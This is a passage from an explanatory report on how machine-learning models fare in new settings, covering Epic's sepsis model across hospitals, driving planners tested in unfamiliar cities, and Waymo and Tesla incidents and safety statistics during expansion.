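| Score needed to catch 60% of tested cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

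The second version beat the first at every site on the same patients. That comparison is more useful than comparing the new study's AUC of 0.82 with the 0.63 reported in 2021, because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Very few of them have sepsis, and they are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. This may also explain part of the difference between sites, since the typical encounter at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours.

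The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour, which removed nearly a third of the cases at Michigan. These omitted cases resemble the photographs rejected in the retinal clinics. A hospital that draws blood more slowly would lose more of its cases, whatever the model's AUC there.

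Alerts remain a burden. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. They suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more accurate.

Most of the evidence suggests that the new version no longer follows doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no loss for Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly. Precision rose in the same analysis, so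 the mix of patients may have changed as well.

### What local training does to the earlier evidence

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version at three sites. A hospital that trains the model on its own records gets one with the same design and list of inputs but different trees. The earlier results give reason to expect that the local model will be useful, but they do not establish its accuracy. The four systems in Wong's study all trained the model this way, and their false-alarm rates still differed by a factor of four.

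Thresholds do not carry over between hospitals either. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the tested cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients while believing the setting was validated.

Local training makes premise 2, that the data match the site, much easier to defend, because the data come from the site. It also makes the hospital responsible for evidence that a vendor would otherwise supply. Mass General Brigham handled this responsibility well. It tested its model on encounters from a later year than the training data, kept the model unchanged during the test and reported results by type of hospital. The AUC was 0.88 at its academic centres, 0.90 at its community hospitals and 0.89 at its two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. So the model's overall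 score, unlike the pooled pneumonia network's, did not come from telling hospitals apart.

Small hospitals would struggle to repeat this. The two critical access hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 50 each, which is very little data for fitting or testing a model with many inputs. They could use the untuned base model, but every system in Wong's study had tuned its copy, so the study provides no evidence about how the base model performs.

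Training on local records also means training on local doctors' decisions. In these studies, a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if they had a culture and antibiotics. If a hospital has 200 sepsis patients and its doctors recognise and treat 150, the other 50 go into the data as patients without sepsis. If the model then flags 90 of the 150 and 10 of the 50, the hospital will measure a sensitivity of 60%, when the true figure is 50%. It will also count those 10 patients as false alarms, although those alerts would have been the most useful to staff. A test at another hospital with the same definition would have the same problem, and only doctors reviewing a sample of records, including those of untreated patients, could find it.

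Live alerts also affect the labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient may then meet the sepsis definition as a result. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The effect of alerts on labels also makes claims about benefit hard to check. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital once an alert based on the original model was in place. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because the alert led staff to record milder cases.

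Each retraining produces a new model that needs its own test, regardless of any rules on changing an approved medical device. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

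## Driving models tested in a city they were not trained in

Carmakers want one driving model to work in many cities, including cities that supplied none of its training data, whereas a hospital can retrain a sepsis model on its own records before turning on the alerts. Researchers have tested how well driving models transfer, mostly with public recordings from a few cities. Some of these models detect objects around the car, while others, called end-to-end planners, turn camera images directly into the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

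### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

A driving system's detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car it finds. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on German recordings and tested them on American ones. They traced much of the drop in accuracy to the size of the cars, which are larger on average in the United States. A laser scanner usually hits only the sides of a car that face it, so a detector has to estimate the hidden dimensions from the cars in its training data.

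A common test counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box share at least 70% of their combined volume. Suppose a detector has learned to predict boxes of about 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres for cars and is tested on a car that measures 4.8 × 2.0 × 1.7 metres. Even if the box is centred exactly on the car, the overlap is 9.4 of 16.3 cubic metres, or 57%, so a car that the detector found is scored as a miss.

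Wang and colleagues corrected this by enlarging each labelled car in the German data, along with its laser points, by the difference between the average German and American car sizes. They then trained the detector further on the altered data. The method needs no labelled American recordings, only an average car size, which vehicle sales figures could supply. Once someone has identified car size as relevant, a reviewer can check it under premise 2, that the data match the site. But one average cannot correct for differences in road layouts or driving habits, which matter more to a planner.

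### A planner moved from Boston to Singapore

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested an end-to-end planner called LAW on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The training set has only 2.12 hours of recordings from Boston and 1.68 from Singapore. The standard version of LAW processes images with Swin, a network pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. The researchers trained the planner on one city or both and compared its plans for the next three seconds with what the human driver did.

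| Trained in | Tested in | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |
| Both | Both | 0.69 m | 0.22% |

The planner trained in Boston had almost ten times the error and 19 times the collision rate in Singapore that it had in Boston. The planner trained in Singapore had only 28% more error in Boston than in Singapore. As with the pneumonia networks, each planner should also be compared with one trained in the test city. In Singapore, the Boston planner's error was 6.7 times that of the local planner. In Boston, the Singapore planner's error was 1.9 times that of the local planner, so the 28% increase understates the effect of that move.

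The last row shows how researchers normally use nuScenes. The standard split has both cities in the training set and the test set, so the error of 0.69 m does not show whether a planner trained in one city would fail in the other. When Zech and colleagues pooled two hospitals' X-rays, the pooled score was misleading because the network could raise it by recognising the hospital. The nuScenes score is a fair measure of driving in Boston and Singapore, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of driving in cities generally.

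### What open-loop scoring measures

These figures come from open-loop scoring, in which the planner never controls a car. It receives a recorded moment of driving, and researchers measure how far its planned positions are from those the human driver reached. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit another road user at that road user's recorded position. In closed-loop testing, a simulated or real car follows the plan, and the planner must then handle the resulting situation.

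Open-loop scoring can give a planner a large error for a safe decision, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human driver changed lanes to pass. It can also understate the effect of small mistakes, because the car is put back on the human driver's path before each new plan, so the mistakes never add up. So although a collision rate of 6.19% is strong evidence that something went badly wrong in Singapore, it doesn't mean that the car would crash in 6% of situations.

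A planner can even score well without camera images. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists results on nuScenes for AD-MLP, a simple network that receives the car's own motion but no images. Its average error was 0.66 m, almost the same as the 0.65 m of SparseDrive-S, a full planner with cameras that also receives the car's motion. Most of the recordings show uneventful driving, and a car's speed is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds. But in the 689 samples where the car had to turn, AD-MLP's collision rate was 1.40%, compared with 0.31% for SparseDrive-S.

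### How much left-hand traffic explains

People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues think this difference helps to explain the planner's failure. This looks like concept shift, since a car turning right at an empty junction should keep close to the near kerb in Boston but cross the opposite lane in Singapore.

However, camera images usually show which side of the road traffic uses, through cues such as parked cars, signs and oncoming vehicles. The planner trained on both cities had an average error of 0.69 m, which it could not have achieved if the same images had required opposite plans in each city. A planner trained only on Boston data does not need to learn these cues, because keeping right is always correct there. In the X-ray studies, recognising the source of an image was a shortcut that caused networks to make errors, whereas a driving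 planner needs to recognise which kind of city it is in. A developer could also supply the side of the road as an input.

Left-hand traffic can't be the whole explanation, because the side of the road changes in both directions of transfer, but the loss was much larger in one of them. The Boston planner's speed was probably wrong too. In Singapore, it was already 3.55 m off at the one-second horizon. To move that far sideways in one second, a car would need a steady sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s², as in an emergency swerve, which a planner trained on ordinary driving is unlikely to propose.

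Yasarla and colleagues, at Qualcomm, tested other planners in the same two cities and found much smaller losses in performance. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, VAD-T had an error of 1.25 m and SparseDrive-S had an error of 0.90 m. In the other direction, the errors were 1.16 m and 1.01 m, so SparseDrive-S did slightly worse in Boston than in Singapore. Their scoring rules differ from those of Naeinian and colleagues, so the absolute figures are not strictly comparable. But if the cities alone caused the near-tenfold increase, other planners should have shown a similar one. Naeinian and colleagues trained each planner only once, so another run might have given a different figure.

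### Self-supervised pretraining as a remedy

Naeinian and colleagues propose replacing the image network with one pretrained with self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. For example, a developer can hide part of each image and train the network to predict it from the rest. They tried three self-supervised methods, I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE, in versions pretrained on everyday photographs and on nuScenes.

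The best result from training in Boston and testing in Singapore came from an I-JEPA network pretrained on nuScenes. Its error in Singapore was 0.95 m, only 1.2 times its error in Boston, and its collision rate was 0.49%, lower than in Boston. But when the researchers trained the same design on Singapore data and tested it there, its error was 4.52 m, about five times as large, and its collision rate was 6.99%. Geography can't explain this result, which is probably due to unstable training.

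The ratio of errors is also a poor way to choose a planner, because a planner that is bad everywhere has a ratio near 1. The supplementary tables list a DINOv2 variant with an error of 4.08 m in both Boston and Singapore. The two sets of figures agree to the second decimal place at every time horizon, so one set may be an accidental copy of the other. For the best I-JEPA variant, a ratio of 1.2 implies an error of about 0.79 m in Boston, but the supplement gives 1.38 m. Someone needs to repeat these runs before developers rely on them, but *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) already cites the study as evidence that self-supervised pretraining improves end-to-end driving.

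Another doubt is whether the pretraining images included Singapore, since nuScenes covers both cities. If they did, the pretraining would still be useful, because unlabelled pictures of a new city cost little to collect, but the test city would no longer be absent from the data.

Their second experiment, on the NAVSIM benchmark, is more informative. NAVSIM covers four cities and simulates the car following its plan for a few seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress with penalties for infractions. The table gives results for a planner that used a conventional image network and also received laser data.

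| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

Every planner trained in a single city scored below 46 in Singapore, including the one trained there. Although people in Singapore drive on the left, the Las Vegas planner did better there than the local planner, probably because it was trained on over 12 times as much data. So a low score in a new city does not show that the move caused it. The Singapore test set is also small, with 13 scenes and just over an hour of driving.

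Self-supervised pretraining helped most when the planner had no laser data. The most consistent variant, an MAE network pretrained on nuScenes, raised the average score in unseen cities by 3 to 5 points over the conventional network. Training on all four cities raised the average in those cities by 21 to 32 points. By that measure, pretraining recovered a tenth to a quarter of what the planner lost by training in a single city.

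### Simulated driving in four German cities and San Francisco

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller closed-loop test of planners trained on nuPlan, a dataset of American and Singaporean driving. They tested the planners in simulation on 1,182 situations that drones had filmed in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of images, so differences in cameras or scenery can't affect them. In the simulation, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The scores in the second and third columns run from 0 to 100.

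| Driver | Familiar cities | New cities | Situations without an at-fault collision | Progress along the human's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 96 | 91 | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 73 | 89% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 93 | 48 | 89% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 37 | 79% | 49% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 93 | 37 | 89% | 39% |
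| PlanTF (imitation) | 84 | 34 | 86% | 36% |

Four of the five planners scored between 90 and 94 in familiar cities, but between 37 and 73 in new ones. PDM-Closed and CaRL caused at-fault collisions equally often, but PDM-Closed got only about 60% as far as CaRL because it stopped or crept along when there were many pedestrians.

Part of the drop comes from harder traffic rather than foreign streets. The researchers chose places with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan contains, including car parks and pedestrian areas. Even in San Francisco, an American city with right-hand traffic, the planners did not match their home scores. PDM-Closed scored 78, CaRL 86 and PLUTO 60, while the Diffusion Planner did no better than in the other new cities. The human drivers lost only five or six points, which suggests that the situations were manageable. However, the researchers had removed every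 recording in which the human caused a collision or left the road, which guaranteed the human figure of 100% without collisions.

CaRL's lead may come partly from its training. Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results, and CaRL's rewards for progress, safety and comfort resemble the benchmark's scoring. Its training also included recovering from its own mistakes, whereas imitation planners learn from recordings of human driving that contain few mistakes. Canevaro and colleagues tested this by adding drifting errors to the steering and acceleration, as a crosswind or a misaligned wheel might. In the familiar cities, the strongest drift lowered the Diffusion Planner's score from 90 to 53 but CaRL's only from 94 to 87. An open-loop test would not have detected this difference.

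The scoring rules did not transfer to the new cities. When the researchers scored human drivers there by nuPlan's original rules, the average fell to about 65, mainly because the rules treated safe manoeuvres as violations. They therefore relaxed several limits, letting a car leave the drivable area by up to 3 m instead of 0.3 m and come within half a second of a collision instead of a full second. This is a failure of premise 4, that the task is the same, because acceptable driving on a crowded German street differs from acceptable driving on a wide American one. Relaxing the limits can only raise the planners' scores, so they would have done no better under the original rules.

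The score also depends on how the test simulates other cars. When Canevaro and colleagues replaced the recorded cars with simulated ones that react to the planner, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 37 to 63, while the recorded human driver's score fell from 91 to 72. A city can't use such a score to estimate how often the planner would crash on its streets.

### Separating scenery and cameras from the rest

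Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, try to separate the appearance of a city from its road layout. For their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, they train models on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and test them on Boston. The tasks are detecting objects, mapping the area around the car, and planning. The CityGen model generates pictures of Singapore's roads with Boston's buildings, vegetation and light. The roads, lanes and vehicles stay in place, so the original labels remain correct. The first column of results below comes from models trained on both cities.

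| Task and measure | Both cities | Singapore only | Singapore plus generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mean average precision (higher is better) | 16.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Mapping, overlap with the true map (higher is better) | 76.0 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Planning, average error (lower is better) | 0.87 m | 1.05 m | 0.98 m |

Detection scores were 38% lower without Boston's data, and mapping scores were 43% lower. Generated images closed 46% of the gap in detection, 35% in planning and 23% in mapping. The smaller gain in mapping makes sense because mapping depends most directly on road layout, which the generated images leave unchanged. Some of the gain came simply from having more pictures, since generated images in Singapore's own style raised the detection score from 10.2 to 11.2, more than a third of the improvement.

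The comparison overstates how much performance drops because a city is new. The models trained on both cities had 28,130 training samples and those trained on Singapore alone had 12,435, so the drop includes the effect of having less than half the data. A fairer baseline would use 12,435 samples drawn from both cities.

A model moved to a new city may also be put in a new car, whose cameras sit in different places. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, isolated this kind of acquisition shift in a driving simulator. They recorded traffic in 115 scenes and replayed it exactly for 14 camera arrangements on vehicles from a sports car to a lorry. Winkler and colleagues had similarly photographed the same moles with and without ink. Five of the camera arrangements differed from a base design of eight cameras in only one way: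 the angles, positions, width of view or number of cameras.

Different camera arrangements substantially changed detection performance, even though the scenes were identical. Bader and colleagues propose a distance between two arrangements that a developer can calculate before training anything. It pairs each camera on one car with its closest equivalent on the other, averages the differences in position, direction and width of view, and adds a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras. If one car has six cameras and the other eight, the penalty is 2 / 8 = 0.25. The distance reliably predicted which moves between arrangements would be harder. A carmaker could use it to decide which vehicles need their own test data, but the study doesn't cover differences in lenses, sensors or image processing, which the simulator kept constant.

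### Whether variety matters more than volume

If a driving model performs worse in a new city, a developer with a limited budget has to choose between more hours of recordings from one city and fewer hours from several. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict how traffic would move and measured their "surprise", the size of their prediction errors, on recordings from Miami and Austin.

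| Training data | Situations | Surprise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| nuPlan, Miami and Austin | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Miami and Austin only | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| nuPlan, Miami and Austin | 263,000 | 0.236 |

Jaiswal concludes that geographic variety predicts transfer better than the amount of data. The experiment does not test that claim, because the mixed models trained on other recordings from Miami and Austin, the test cities. Jaiswal drew the 63,000 mixed situations at random from a pool in which 76% came from those two cities, so about 48,000 were local. The nuPlan-only model had no local data, although its data came from several cities in two countries. The first two rows therefore mostly show the benefit of local data.

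The evidence against volume, in the third row, is weak because it comes from one training run that became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution about it. Surprise is also a flawed measure for comparing models, because each model predicts its own internal representation of the traffic and the errors are therefore not on the same scale. A model that represented every situation identically would have a surprise of zero and be useless. Jaiswal acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether lower surprise means better detection or planning.

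The NAVSIM scores on the same question are mixed. In Boston, a planner trained on 12 hours of local driving scored 73.3, and one trained on 73 hours from Las Vegas scored 67.0. In Pittsburgh, the Las Vegas planner beat the local one by 55.1 to 52.9. To measure the value of variety, researchers would have to train models on equal amounts of data from one, two, four and eight cities, and test every model in cities that none of them had trained on.

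Yasarla and colleagues measured how much local data a planner needs to adapt. The Boston-trained SparseDrive-S had an error of 0.90 m in Singapore. Retraining it on a random 5% of Singapore's labelled data, roughly 600 samples, reduced the error to 0.89 m, while 15% reduced it to 0.82 m and all the data to 0.54 m. Their method, RoCA, compares each new scene with a library of typical driving situations and estimates how uncertain its prediction is. When they labelled only the 5% of samples with the greatest uncertainty and retrained with RoCA, the error fell to 0.67 m. The skin model in the study by Rikhye and colleagues also gained most from local cases unlike those it had trained on.

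### Darkness, blur and snow

Weather and season change within one city, so a planner can fail in January on streets where it passed its tests in July. Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of weather, light and season from those of the city.

Yasarla and colleagues simulated low light and motion blur by digitally altering the nuScenes test images. They trained SparseDrive-S on the ordinary images from both cities.

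| Test images | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.65 m | 0.14% |
| Low light | 0.58 m | 0.15% |
| Motion blur | 0.73 m | 0.37% |

The paper reports a significant drop in performance under both blur and low light. The collision rate more than doubled under blur, but in low light the error was smaller than on unaltered images and the collision rate was almost the same. The low-light results do not show that the planner drives well at night. SparseDrive-S also receives the car's speed, and AD-MLP's results show that motion data alone can produce a low open-loop error, so the test could miss a serious loss of vision. With about 6,000 test samples, a collision rate of 0.14% is also only about eight collisions.

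Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce headlight glare, wet reflections or pedestrians who appear only at the edge of the beam. Snow is even harder to imitate because it covers lane markings and narrows the road. Yasarla and colleagues claim in their 2026 conference slides that RoCA also improves planning in snow and fog, but the slides give no figures for either.

At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 m to brake to a stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 49 m on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. Thin ice can look like a wet road, so two nearly identical images may call for very different speeds. Better images would not solve this problem, so the planner needs other information, such as the temperature or wheel slip. Left-hand traffic, by contrast, usually leaves visible evidence that a planner could learn to use.

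No amount of data from Singapore would help with this, and recordings from a snowy city would help only if they included measurements of the car's grip as well as its camera images. A developer can instead exclude ice and snow from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The car must then detect, before it needs to brake, that it has left those conditions.

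## Driverless services and driver assistance entering new places

A driverless taxi company decides where and when its cars drive, so it can leave out freeways or a whole city until it has evidence that the cars can handle them. Its operational design domain lists the permitted streets, speed limits, weather and hours. Waymo calls its system Level 4 automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) defines a Level 4 car as one that does all the driving itself, but only within set areas or conditions. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's, depends on a person at the wheel to catch its mistakes.

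### Opening a new city

An operator usually starts by having people drive sensor-equipped cars through the city to map its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel, and engineers study each time the specialist has to take over. They also replay recorded scenes in simulation and vary them, such as by making a pedestrian step out earlier. If the results are good enough, the operator removes the specialist, carries its own employees as passengers, and then admits the public, often in a small area that it enlarges in stages.

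Supervised driving in a new city, like an external test at a new hospital, can expose a hidden difference (premise 3), but only if that difference turns up during the tests. For example, a company that tests in a city from June to August will meet almost no school buses.

There is more evidence of preparation for left-hand traffic and snow than of results. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo would begin collecting data with human drivers at the wheel in Tokyo, where people drive on the left. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also carries passengers in Denver. Denver gets plenty of snow, but an operator can suspend rides until the roads are clear, so service there does not show that the cars can drive on snow. The number of miles they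 have driven on snow without a specialist would be better evidence.

### School buses in Austin

In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop sign. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The news prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its own buses. By 20 November it had found 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, about 1.5 a week (Community Impact, 2025).

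Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had a feature that kept cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Engineers found the fault in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

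If this account is complete, the cause was common to all the cars. They ran the same software, and the Atlanta car behaved like those in Austin. Passing a stopped school bus with its stop arms out is illegal in all 50 states, according to Futurism, so the Texas rule was not unusual.

Austin stood out because its school district could detect when Waymo's vehicles illegally passed school buses. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, School Transportation News reports. Its bus drivers had not reported any of the passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman infers in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that other cities probably had illegal passes that nobody saw.

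The August release does not explain all the violations. Austin's count begins in the first week of classes in August, but the release reached most cars only in mid-September. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards (Education Week, 2026), so some of those may also predate the release. Violations also continued after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, although schools were closed for part of that time.

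A later case had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB investigators counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus. Testing the driving software alone would not have covered the assistant's mistake, but passengers and children depend on both the software and the assistants.

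There may also have been a local cause. Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, according to Texas Tribune (2026), and the company mentioned "various light patterns and conditions" in a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Engineers evidently thought the buses' lights might matter, but nobody has published a finding that they did.

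Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A software fault recurs in every car until engineers correct it. Evidence about safety also depends on the software. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but with software that predated the August release. An update can therefore make a safety record less reliable as evidence, even in the city where the operator built that record.

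### Floods and freeway construction

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car but did not stop it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the car ended up in Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so cars in other cities shared the weakness that heavy rain exposed in Texas. More pictures of floods might not have helped, because the software had detected the dangerous water and still did not stop the car.

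Waymo's first remedy, on the same day, was to narrow the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This is much faster than retraining a model, but the operator has to predict where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

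An operator can also extend its domain by adding a new kind of road in a familiar city. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused the service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026)). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A map made in advance also helps little when a road crew closes a lane overnight.

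Despite the repairs, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo already had long experience on city streets in the region where these failures happened.

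### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Tesla released its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in China on 25 February 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025). The system is trained mainly on video of people driving. A think tank affiliated with China's state news agency reports that the system needs at least a million clips to perform acceptably (in Geopolitechs, *Can Tesla's FSD Succeed in China?*). Tesla had 1.7 million cars in China that could in principle have supplied them.

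Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China did not allow the company to send training video abroad and that the US government did not allow it to train the system in China (Notebookcheck). After the launch, he said Tesla had instead trained the system in simulation, using publicly available internet video of Chinese roads and signs (Electrek).

Musk had warned in January 2025 that bus lanes would be a problem, because cars may use them only at certain hours and drivers who get the time wrong are fined. The correct action can differ between 8 a.m. and noon even if the lane looks the same, so the software must understand the sign and know the time as well as see clearly. Internet video shows the signs but may not reliably show when drivers obey them.

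After the launch, a Chinese review team counted 34 traffic violations and 24 interventions by the driver while testing one Tesla, CarScoops reports. A year later, some owners praised the system for driving like a human, while others posted tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). These reports are good evidence of violations but poor evidence of their frequency, because the review team's count comes without a distance or a human driver's count on the same route, and owners are more likely to post a ticket than an uneventful journey. The reports also don't show how much missing local video, rather than other weaknesses in the system, contributed to the violations.

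Tesla's launch in China met premise 1 because the company knew beforehand that bus lanes mattered. But it lacked the corresponding local data (premise 2), and some lane rules differed from those the system had learned (premise 4).

### The evidence that expansion has worked

There is also substantial evidence of success for Waymo. It was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. None of the three recall filings described above lists an unfamiliar city's road layout or driving habits as a cause. This is some evidence that mapping and supervised driving handle the differences they are designed to find.

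*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who compared driverless cars with human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-recorded crashes. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and intersections vary a great deal from city to city.

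Insurance claims give a partly separate check because they do not depend on police reports. In a study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with new cars that have modern driver assistance, they had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)).

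### Adjusting the human benchmark for location

A fair comparison has to allow for where the cars drive, because city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. An earlier insurance study calibrated its human benchmark by zip code. The general method divides the area into districts and calculates

adjusted human rate = sum over districts of (share of driverless miles in the district) × (human crash rate in the district)

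Suppose humans have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If driverless cars do 70% of their driving downtown, the human rate adjusted to match is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A driverless rate of 2.4 is 50% below the adjusted human rate, but only 14% below the unadjusted one. This adjustment is the importance weighting used earlier for covariate shift, applied to human drivers.

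The adjustment estimates how human drivers would have done on the streets where the driverless cars have already driven. For a new city, an analyst can calculate the human crash rate from local claims but has no driverless rate to compare with it. Anyone who expects the same 80% reduction there assumes that the ratio of driverless to human crash rates stays constant, which is a form of premise 3.

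Differences within a district also remain. Suppose humans do 5% of their driving in heavy rain, at three times their dry-weather crash rate. Their average rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 times their dry-weather rate. A driverless service that stops operating in heavy rain and otherwise crashes exactly as often as humans would look 9% safer. This effect would hardly change a measured reduction of 80%, but the service's record would still contain no evidence about driving in heavy rain. Similarly, Waymo's 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025 include at most about two months of public freeway service in California.

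Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault and no injuries or collisions in the recent construction-zone incidents on Highway 101. California's regulator still called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

A combined crash rate for several cities can hide a bad result in one. Suppose an operator drives 98% of its miles in established cities, where it has a fifth of the human crash rate, and 2% in a new city, where it has twice the human rate. Its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 2 ≈ 0.24 of the human rate, so it could still report a 76% reduction.

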